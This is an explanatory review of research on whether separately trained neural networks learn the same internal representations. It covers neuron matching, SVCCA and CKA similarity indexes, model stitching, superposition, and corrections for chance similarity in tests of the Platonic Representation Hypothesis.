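# Evidence on convergent representations in neural networks before the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

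## What it means for two networks to learn the same representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training determines how each layer computes its numbers, so researchers have long asked whether two networks trained separately end up with the same internal numbers, or at least equivalent ones. The question drew new attention after Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that very different kinds of networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. Part of their case rests on experiments from the preceding decade, which compared networks unit by unit, scored whole layers for similarity, or joined the front of one network to the back of another. These experiments did not all test the same claim, largely because "the same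 representation" can mean several things.

### A layer as a table of numbers

A layer consists of units (artificial neurons), each of which produces one number, its activation, for every input. If a layer of 512 units processes 1,000 photographs, its activations form a table with 1,000 rows and 512 columns. This table is the layer's representation. Each row holds the layer's response to one photograph, and each column holds one unit's responses to all of them. (In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, "unit" here means one filter's output, or channel.) *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a representation as this kind of table. Huh and colleagues define it slightly differently, as the function that assigns a list of numbers to each input. Under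 their definition, the table is a sample of that function, and different photographs would give a different table.

Two networks can learn the same representation and still have different weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If unit 3 of a layer responds to vertical edges and unit 40 to patches of green, swapping the two along with their incoming and outgoing connections leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of just ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing in ordinary training favours one over another. Comparing weights directly therefore fails even when two training runs share their architecture, data and objective and differ only in the seed, the random starting point.

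*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another change, besides reordering units, that leaves a network's output the same. With activation functions such as the common ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights.

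Two sets of weights can look unrelated and still compute the same function. The tables of activations have the same problem, because reordering the units shuffles the columns. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that subtracting a table from a column-shuffled copy of itself almost never gives zero, although the two are intuitively identical. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, mention that feeding one network's activations straight into the later layers of a reordered copy would not work.

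Klabunde and colleagues stress that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. Two equally accurate classifiers therefore may or may not have similar representations. To find out, researchers have to measure the similarity, and decide beforehand which differences count.

### Four meanings of "the same"

Two networks can match **unit for unit**, meaning that every unit in one has a partner in the other that responds to the same inputs in the same way, and only the order of the units differs. Williams and colleagues call this the "most stringent" notion of similarity. If it held, anyone who knew what each unit in one network responds to could interpret the other using only a list of which units correspond. Studies that match individual neurons test for this, starting for deep networks with Li, Yosinski and colleagues in 2015.

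Two networks can learn the same representation **up to a rotation**, meaning they arrange the inputs in the same way, even if no single unit in one matches a unit in the other. Each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so 1,000 photographs form a cloud of 1,000 points. Rotating the cloud changes each unit's responses, because each axis now mixes values from several of the old axes, but it preserves every distance and angle between photographs. (Mirror images and reorderings of the axes count as rotations here.) Similarity indexes that compare distances or similarities between inputs test for this kind of match, above all centered kernel alignment (CKA), which also ignores the overall size of the cloud.

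This way of comparing networks is older than deep learning. In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that nobody could tell whether two networks' activation spaces were the same without first establishing that their dimensions meant the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998; journal version 2000), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match as long as the distances do. They trained small networks, with three hidden units each, to sort colour samples into five named colours, using four different encodings of the samples and five random starts for each encoding. They measured the distance between every pair of samples inside each network and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations all exceeded 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. Between networks with different encodings, they stayed above 0.8 for three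 of the four encodings and were somewhat lower for the fourth, which just numbered the samples in order. Networks with three hidden units and five categories have little room to differ, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than that large networks learn similar representations.

A looser standard counts two representations as **the same up to any invertible linear map**. The cloud may also be stretched, squashed or sheared, provided that the change can be undone. Distances need not be preserved, but the information that a weighted sum of the units can read out must be. Raghu and colleagues made a good argument for this standard in 2017. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so its weights could be adjusted to compensate for any such change without altering what the network does. Canonical correlation analysis, an old statistical method that looks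 for the best-correlated pairs of directions in two tables, tests for this kind of sameness. SVCCA, the variant that Raghu and colleagues introduced, first drops the directions in which activations vary little. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a linear map therefore leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the same directions are kept after this step.

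Kornblith and colleagues also object to the standard of ignoring every invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such as 512 units and 500 photographs, and none of the rows are redundant, a linear map can carry the 500 points to any other 500 positions. Every representation of this kind therefore gets the same score. They also argue from training. With the usual random starting weights, stretching a layer's activations changes how training tends to go, but rotating them does not. They also found that the directions in which activations vary most are similar from one seed to the next, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. The case for ignoring only rotations is not conclusive, though, because the doubling-and-halving trick above changes one column of the table and leaves the function alone, yet is not a rotation. As Kornblith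 and colleagues note, an index unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of single units would be unaffected by every invertible linear map, which is the standard they reject.

The last meaning is that one network's representation is **usable by another network's later layers**. To test this, researchers use model stitching: they take the first part of one trained network and the last part of another, freeze both, and train only a small connecting layer between them. If the combination performs about as well as the network that supplied the last part, the representation is usable. Stitching depends on the task in a way that the other comparisons do not. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation, which would lower CKA, although the connecting layer could discard the noise. One network's representation may also be usable by another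 without the reverse being true.

Some of these meanings imply others. If two networks match unit for unit, they also match up to a rotation, and if they match up to a rotation, they also match up to a linear map. When both layers are fully connected, a linear connecting layer can learn that map. None of these implications holds in reverse. A stitched network that works well is therefore no evidence that individual neurons match, and networks whose neurons don't match may still arrange their inputs in the same way.

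This nesting holds only for perfect matches, and real scores are partial. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whereas canonical correlation counts all directions equally. Two networks that agree only in their few highest-variance directions can therefore score high on CKA and low on canonical correlation, even though CKA has the stricter standard for a perfect match.

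### Five claims about similarity

Whichever meaning a study adopts, it also has to choose which networks to compare. This gives five separate claims:

1. Similarity across seeds: networks with the same architecture, data and objective become alike from different random starts.
2. Similarity across architectures: networks of different design, depth or width become alike.
3. Similarity across training data: networks become alike although they learned from different examples or different datasets. Images against text would be an extreme case.
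4. Similarity across objectives: networks become alike although they trained for different goals, such as predicting human labels in one case and learning from unlabelled images in the other.
5. Growth with scale: networks become more alike as they become larger or better.

Only growth in similarity with scale counts as convergence in the sense of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and the other claims can all be true without it. If pairs of small networks and pairs of large networks both scored 0.8 on some similarity index, the networks would be very similar but not converging. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 would be convergence, even though the similarity stayed low. Huh and colleagues found something like this when they compared language models with vision models. The score rose steadily with the quality of the language model but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether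 the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Whether networks converge with scale also depends on what one means by "the same", and growth with scale is harder to measure because an index's scores must be comparable between small and large networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that on several popular indexes even unrelated representations score higher when the layers are wider, and that searching more pairs of layers for the best match inflates the result further. Once they corrected for both effects, the growth largely disappeared from indexes that compare the whole arrangement of the inputs, but remained in those that compare only which inputs are each other's neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) distinguish instead between links and distances. In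 their tests, networks increasingly agreed on which inputs are linked, even in a tree of links that spans the whole dataset, while agreement on the exact distances grew much less.

### Snowflakes, Anna Karenina and reality

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network learns a different representation. Even two training runs that differ only in their random seed could produce incompatible representations, and changing the data, architecture or objective would make them differ more. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. The name comes from the first sentence of Tolstoy's novel, about happy families being alike.

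The Anna Karenina picture suggests two predictions. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that layers from one successful network should work inside another, even if the two differ in seed, architecture or task. The second, "more is better", is that a network with more data, more units or longer training should learn a better version of the same representation, so its layers should improve a weaker network. This second prediction is similar to the claim that networks become more alike with scale, but it is not the same, because a strong network's layers could improve a weak one even if strong networks were no more like one another than weak ones are.

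The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds a reason to the Anna Karenina scenario. It holds that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging to a "shared statistical model of reality". Huh and colleagues argue that a photograph and its caption are both projections of the same events in the world, so a network that models either one well enough ends up modelling the events. They suggest three pressures towards convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, and deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

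Even if two networks have similar representations, showing that those representations also resemble reality takes a separate argument. The similarity might arise because the networks trained on similar data or because their designers made similar choices. Huh and colleagues themselves list researchers' preferences and the available hardware among the possible contributors. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers call any internal encoding a representation, whereas philosophers usually require more before they say that a state stands for something. If an internal state occurs for dogs and also for horses in bad light, finding the same state in a second network does not settle whether it represents dogs. On Landau and Keren's view, alignment is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

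### The earlier evidence in the hypothesis

The second section of Huh and colleagues' "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gathers the evidence that representations are converging. The paper characterises each representation by the similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs, which stay the same if the representation is rotated. Its own experiments use a more lenient comparison, counting how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

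As evidence that different networks can be aligned, they cite several earlier works:

- Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who introduced stitching, for the finding that a network trained on the ImageNet photographs can be aligned with one trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, while keeping good performance, and for the finding that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones.
- Bansal and colleagues, for the finding that networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained on labels.
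- Moschella and colleagues (2022), who described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, for joining networks without training a connecting layer at all, so that an encoder trained in one language, such as English, works with a decoder in another, such as French.
- Dravid and colleagues (2023), for "Rosetta Neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

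"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cites Kornblith and colleagues, along with a 2021 paper by Roeder, Metz and Kingma, for the claim that alignment grows with scale. It also reports a new test of 78 vision models, in which the models that could solve more tasks were also more alike.

Huh and colleagues mention SVCCA in the section only as an example of a metric, alongside CKA, and do not use Raghu and colleagues' results with it as evidence. They do not discuss *Convergent Learning: Do different neural networks learn the same representations?*, the 2015 paper by Li, Yosinski and colleagues.

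## Matching individual neurons across networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked the strictest version of the question, whether each unit in one deep network has a partner in another. They trained four networks on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks closely followed the design of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. All four reached almost the same top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the first guess is right), between 58.65% and 58.84%.

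### One partner per unit

To compare two units, Li and colleagues ran both networks on the ImageNet validation images and computed the correlation between the units' activations across all images and, in convolutional layers, all positions within each image. Correlation is unaffected by a unit's average level and scale, which matters because the most active units in a layer can be ten or a hundred times as active on average as the least active. As a check, they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

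Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. Semi-matching gives each unit whichever partner it correlates with best, so several units may share one. The two methods mostly agreed on the best-matched units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often correlated much less strongly. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with a unit that has little to do with faces.

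The best pairs in conv1 had correlations near 1, and the worst had about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. In conv4, only about 30 of the 384 units had such a counterpart. Even 0.5 is a low threshold, since at that level one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

### Predicting one unit from several

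A unit without a partner might still be a mixture of a few units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a "mapping layer", which predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. It resembles the connecting layer used in stitching, except that it is trained to reproduce activations. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer units contributing to each prediction.

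In the first two layers, a few units in one network were enough to predict each unit in the other. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.001 increased the prediction error only from 0.170 to 0.172 in conv1 and from 0.372 to 0.392 in conv2. At a penalty of 0.01, both errors jumped to around 0.5. With the settings Li and colleagues chose, the mapping layer used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2.

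The mapping layer failed in conv3 to conv5, where the error was between 0.43 and 0.49 even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why. The representations might be unique to each network, or training might have found a poor mapping. Training seems to have been at least part of the problem, because in all five layers the error was lower with a very light penalty (0.0001) than with none, even though a layer without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised one can.

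Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably but not others, and that networks share small subspaces but not the particular units that span them. The subspace spanned by a few units is the set of all their weighted sums. When they clustered units from both networks by correlation, for example, one cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all responding to green objects. The evidence for shared subspaces is best in conv1 and conv2, where the mapping layer worked. They compared only networks that differed in seed, and left other architectures and training data to future work.

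### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, thought these methods too improvised and defined exactly when two groups of units match. (John Hopcroft was an author of both papers.) They treat a unit's activations over all inputs as a vector. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if, for every unit in X, some weighted sum of the vectors in Y approximates that unit's vector with an error of at most a chosen fraction ε of its length, and the same holds in the other direction.

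Combining two matches gives another match, so every pair of layers has a single largest one. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units, removes any that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. The similarity score is the share of units that remain. Wang and colleagues also look for "simple matches", which do not break down into smaller ones. Many simple matches with one unit from each network would mean that individual neurons in one network correspond to individual neurons in the other.

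Wang and colleagues applied this method to VGG and ResNet networks, two standard convolutional designs. In each experiment, they trained five networks from different random seeds on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. In most convolutional layers, the largest match was very small, and in deep networks it was close to zero. Layers near the input and output often had larger matches, which they attributed to the networks receiving the same images and having to give the same answers. Even in those layers, small simple matches were rare.

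This result shows much less similarity between networks than the 2015 one, partly because the test is stricter. If two units correlate at 0.5 and their activations are centred on zero, predicting one from the other leaves an error of about 87% of the vector's length. A pair that only just passed the 2015 threshold would therefore fail as a match at any ε below about 0.87. Removing one unit can also lead to further removals, because fewer units are left to reproduce those in the other network. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differ so much or whether subspace matching is a poor measure, and later work using CKA found a different result for middle layers.

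### Shared axes

If networks share subspaces but not the units that span them, individual units may have no special role, and a rotated set of axes might work equally well. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They randomly rotated the first layer's outputs just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. In a network without activation functions, the next layer could undo the rotation. In this network, accuracy fell substantially, about as far as when they left the frozen layers at random starting weights, so the choice of axes matters.

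Networks trained from different seeds nonetheless do not learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues matched units one-to-one between pairs of ResNet-20 networks and made the networks up to 32 times wider. The average correlation between matched units hardly changed with width, and it was lower for trained pairs than for untrained ones except in the narrowest networks. In two other architectures, the correlation rose considerably when they copied the first two blocks of layers from the first network into the second and kept them frozen.

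Earlier work had found that, after reordering their units, one can average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which makes the networks look nearly identical apart from unit order. But Brown and colleagues found that wide networks also cope better than narrow ones with being averaged with a random network, so much of the improvement with width seems to come from robustness to noise.

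In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) found more agreement. They compared ResNet and VGG networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds, then rotated one network's axes at random and matched the units again. In ResNet-18, the one-to-one matching scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would have made no difference. The scores also fell in the other three convolutional networks and in a ResNet-50 trained without labels. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, rotation made no measurable difference, so they showed no shared axes.

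A partial match between neurons is compatible with both findings, because Brown and colleagues tested whether the correlation approaches 1 and Kapoor and colleagues tested whether it is higher than with a random rotation. The two papers do disagree about training, since Kapoor and colleagues found that trained networks matched better than untrained ones. The papers used different datasets, networks and scores, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

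One-to-one matching also has the problem that it pairs every unit, including those with no counterpart. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) let some units stay unmatched. They applied the method to two ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and generated the images that most excite each unit. These images looked alike across the two networks for well-matched units but diverged for unmatched ones. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their best and worst pairs.

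### Units shared by very different models

Later work thus supports the 2015 finding of partial matching, and some of it extends the finding to networks that differ in more than their random seed. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which Huh and colleagues cite, compared eight vision models: one trained to classify labelled images, three trained on unlabelled images, one trained on images with captions, and three image generators. The researchers created 1,600 images with a generator, ran the other models on them, and correlated units across images and positions, regardless of layer. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. Units with matches in all the models compared typically fell into around 50 concepts, such as a hand, a fish or an object's outline.

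This is good evidence that some units recur across architectures and objectives. It is weaker evidence that they recur across training datasets, because six of the eight models were trained on ImageNet. Fifty shared concepts is also a small number for networks with thousands of units, and the neighbour rule sets no minimum correlation.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how this core changes as models grow. They compared vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, running the language models on about 10 million tokens (word fragments) of text. This time, two units counted as shared only if each was the other's single nearest neighbour. The number of shared units grew as a power of the total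 number, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7.

An exponent below 1 means that the number of shared units grows more slowly than the network. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units. Over that fiftyfold increase, the fitted exponents imply 7 to 15 times as many shared units, while their share of the total falls to less than a third of its initial value. Untrained networks gave few matches and no trend, so the growth isn't simply a result of having more units to choose from. Looser versions of the neighbour rule found more pairs, but the exponent stayed below 1.

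Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether one measures the number of shared units or their proportion. Larger networks share a smaller proportion of their units, and Brown and colleagues found that correlations stayed flat as networks got wider, which does not suggest growing similarity either. The shared units do become more specific, however. One unit in a Pythia model, which had a matching unit in an OPT model, distinguished JavaScript from code in several other languages almost perfectly.

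Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by limited capacity. A network has more features to represent than units, so the most useful features each get their own unit and the rest share units, an arrangement called superposition. The single-feature units recur in other networks, but the mix of features in shared units differs between networks.

### Looking beneath the units

Superposition could make two networks look more different than they are. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. If a unit in one network carries a single feature, and its best match in the other network mixes *n* independent features equally, including that one, the two units correlate at 1/√*n*. The correlation is 0.58 with three features and 0.45 with five, which is below the 2015 threshold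 even though both networks represent the feature.

Longon and colleagues tried to undo the mixing of features across units with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They first trained toy networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks trained from different seeds mixed their common features differently, and almost no unit had a partner correlated above 0.5. Matching dictionary features instead of units sharply raised the matching scores for networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered them for networks with 8 units, possibly because those networks had kept different features. In ImageNet classifiers trained from different seeds, the scores rose in the deep layers. Some of the units that Li and colleagues could not match may therefore have carried features that both networks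 had learned.

However, the dictionaries themselves depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none, and the stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations.

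The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run. Li and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion about units. Both autoencoder studies kept the underlying network fixed, however, so the instability comes from the autoencoders. When dictionary features from two separately trained networks fail to match, some of the mismatch may also come from the autoencoders, and the score may understate how similar the networks are.

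## Scoring the similarity of whole layers: SVCCA and CKA

Two layers can hold nearly the same information even if few of their units match. Similarity indexes test for this by comparing whole layers, even layers of different widths. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to compare deep networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

### How SVCCA works

SVCCA starts from two tables of activations for the same inputs and reduces them to one number:

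1. In each layer, find the directions (weighted sums of units) along which the activations vary most. Keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance and drop the rest.
2. Find the direction in one layer and the direction in the other whose values correlate best across the inputs. Then find the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one layer has no directions left.
3. Average the correlations.

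SVCCA needs its first step because CCA alone ignores how much each direction matters. Raghu and colleagues give the example of comparing a layer of 50 directions with two layers of 200, both of which contain those 50. The other 150 directions are noise in one of the larger layers and carry useful information in the other. CCA gives the same result for both comparisons, but dropping the noise first makes the results differ.

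In their main test on CIFAR-10, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different seeds and ran SVCCA on corresponding layers. They then restricted a layer's output to the top-ranked directions, without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Matching that accuracy with individual units, chosen either at random or for being the most active, took far more than 25. So a network's accuracy depends mostly on the directions it shares with the other network. This is some evidence of similarity across seeds, though a late layer may not need many directions to separate ten categories.

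The comparisons of whole layers showed less agreement. Between two networks trained from different seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so. Wang and colleagues later found much the same pattern by matching groups of units. Between a ResNet and a plain convolutional network, the low layers were noticeably similar and the higher layers progressively less so.

These comparisons take up little of the paper, which is mainly about training. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its own final state. They found that layers near the input settle first, and proposed freezing layers in that order to save computation. They did not test whether larger networks are more alike.

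### From CCA to CKA

Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA cannot distinguish layers unless there are more inputs than units. Adding inputs is not always practical, because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

Their alternative, CKA, compares inputs instead of units. After subtracting each unit's mean, one takes the dot product of every pair of rows in a layer's table, which gives a new table of how similar the layer makes each pair of inputs. Doing this for both layers gives two tables of the same size, whatever the layers' widths. CKA is the cosine similarity between them, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. In the most common version, linear CKA, there is a shortcut:

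CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are the two centred tables of activations, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator sums the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. The denominator makes a layer compared with itself score 1.

A layer with two uncorrelated units, *a* and *b*, each with a variance of 1, shows how the measures differ. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. The best correlation between an old unit and a new one is 1/√2, or about 0.71. CCA is 1 because a linear map can undo the rotation, and CKA is 1 because rotation doesn't change the dot product between the layer's activations for any two inputs.

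Now suppose we multiply *a* by 10 instead of rotating the layer. Each unit still correlates perfectly with its original values, so CCA is still 1. If we leave out a factor that cancels, the numerator of CKA is 10² + 1² = 101. The denominator is √(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²), or about 141.4, so CKA is about 0.71.

| Change to the layer | Best unit correlation | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
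| One unit stretched tenfold | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

SVCCA also gives 1 in the second case, but its first step discards one of the two units, because the stretched unit now accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for any similarity index. If two networks differ only in seed, each layer of the first should be most similar to the same layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often this held. It held 99.3% of the time with linear CKA. With SVCCA it held at most 15.1% of the time, and with CCA at most 10.6%, depending on how one averages the correlations. Changing SVCCA's 99% threshold did not help. The figure was 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA, a variant by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) that gives more weight to directions that matter more in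 the original layer.

This result gave evidence of similarity between middle layers, where SVCCA and the matching of unit groups had found little in common between networks trained from different seeds. But the test only shows that corresponding layers are more alike than non-corresponding layers, not that they are very alike.

CKA's advantage also did not hold for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of their encoders, taking representations at four points in a sublayer. All the indexes did reasonably well, and the better version of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. At one of these, CCA scored 95.2% and linear CKA 73.6%. The test used 75,804 tokens, probably far more than the number of units in a layer, which may be why CCA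 did so much better here.

### Width, architecture and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to compare networks of different widths. Networks trained from different seeds were more similar when they were wider, with CKA approaching 1. Similarity levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. This is the paper's main evidence that similarity grows with scale. Brown and colleagues, however, found that correlations between matched units hardly changed with width. The two results are compatible if greater width makes the overall arrangement of inputs more similar across networks without making individual units match more closely.

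In the width experiment, networks were also generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, which fits less well with the idea of a common endpoint.

CKA showed matching layers in networks with and without residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it in a ResNet. In deeper networks, the extra layers seemed to fall between the existing ones. The other indexes showed no meaningful correspondence across architectures.

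To test the effect of training data, Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Their early layers were similar, much more so than in untrained networks, but their later layers differed.

CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds shared far fewer high-variance directions than they had units. In the penultimate layer, which has 64 units, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA was similar when they computed it within each category separately, so the networks agree to some extent on how images of the same category relate to one another, not only on how to sort images into categories.

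These results support only part of the claim Huh and colleagues cite them for, that alignment increases with both model scale and dataset size. Kornblith and colleagues varied width, depth, residual connections, batch normalization (a way of rescaling activations during training) and the choice of dataset, but not the amount of data. They used depth to study how layers correspond, not to test whether deeper networks are more alike. Their results therefore support the claim only by showing that similarity increases with width in small image classifiers. Any support for the claim about dataset size has to come from the paper by Roeder, Metz and Kingma that Huh and colleagues also cite.

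Morcos and colleagues had already found the width effect in 2018 using their own index. They also found that networks that generalize, trained on correct labels, have more similar representations than networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized. This fits the idea that good solutions resemble one another, but random labels are an extreme case, so we can infer little from this result about the difference between a good network and a slightly better one.

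Two other studies found that some layers differ between networks trained from different seeds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021) found that networks that are very large for their training set often develop a long block of consecutive layers with nearly the same representation. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks, but the block differed from one seed to the next. Greater size can therefore make part of a network less similar to the corresponding part of other networks. *Individual Differences Among Deep Neural Network Models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) compared the distances between representations of inputs in networks that differed only in seed. The networks were about equally accurate, but their intermediate and later layers differed substantially. This is compatible with the layer-identification results,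 since two corresponding layers can differ a good deal and still be each other's closest match.

### Scores that rise by chance

CKA has a milder version of the problem that Kornblith and colleagues found in CCA. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, and the units vary independently, the layer's responses to any two inputs tend to be nearly at right angles. The table of similarities between inputs then has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the layers are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues proved for a simple model that, with a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as layers widen, no matter how low the true value is.

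*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs are paired at random. This average depends on each layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If both layers have the same effective dimension, the average is that dimension divided by one less than the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 for an effective dimension of 100 and 0.29 for 300.

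This bias probably does not explain most of the 2019 width result. Kornblith and colleagues used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, so even a chance level of 0.1 would require an effective dimension of about 1,000. The bias matters much more for tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which use about 1,000 inputs and much larger models. In Gröger and colleagues' version of these tests, the widest models had eight times as many units as there were inputs.

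Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that chance fully explains the width effect, because real representations are far from random. They suggest that part of the effect is real because wider layers have more room to give each attribute of an input its own direction, which reduces interference between attributes and makes the similarities between inputs more accurate. In 30 models, the directions found by sparse autoencoders did overlap less in wider representations. But Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level directly in pretrained vision models and found that it also rose with width, so chance and reduced interference may both contribute.

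### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues' correction works with any similarity index. They compute the score, then shuffle the inputs of one network and compute it again, so that one network's response to a photograph is paired with the other's response to a different photograph. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat the shuffling at least 200 times and usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The calibrated score is the real score minus the threshold, divided by the maximum possible score minus the threshold. With a maximum of 1 and a threshold of 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. Scores below the threshold become zero.

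Gröger and colleagues also correct for the search over pairs of layers by picking the best pair again after each shuffle and calibrating against the scores of those best pairs.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. For each index, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance affects this overlap much less, because its chance level is about 10/1,023, or 1%, however wide the layer is. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of index, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with the language model's ability.

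Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration may have removed the CKA trend. Chance CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best pair tends to depend on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If the chance level rises faster than the real score as models grow, calibration can turn an upward trend into a downward one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

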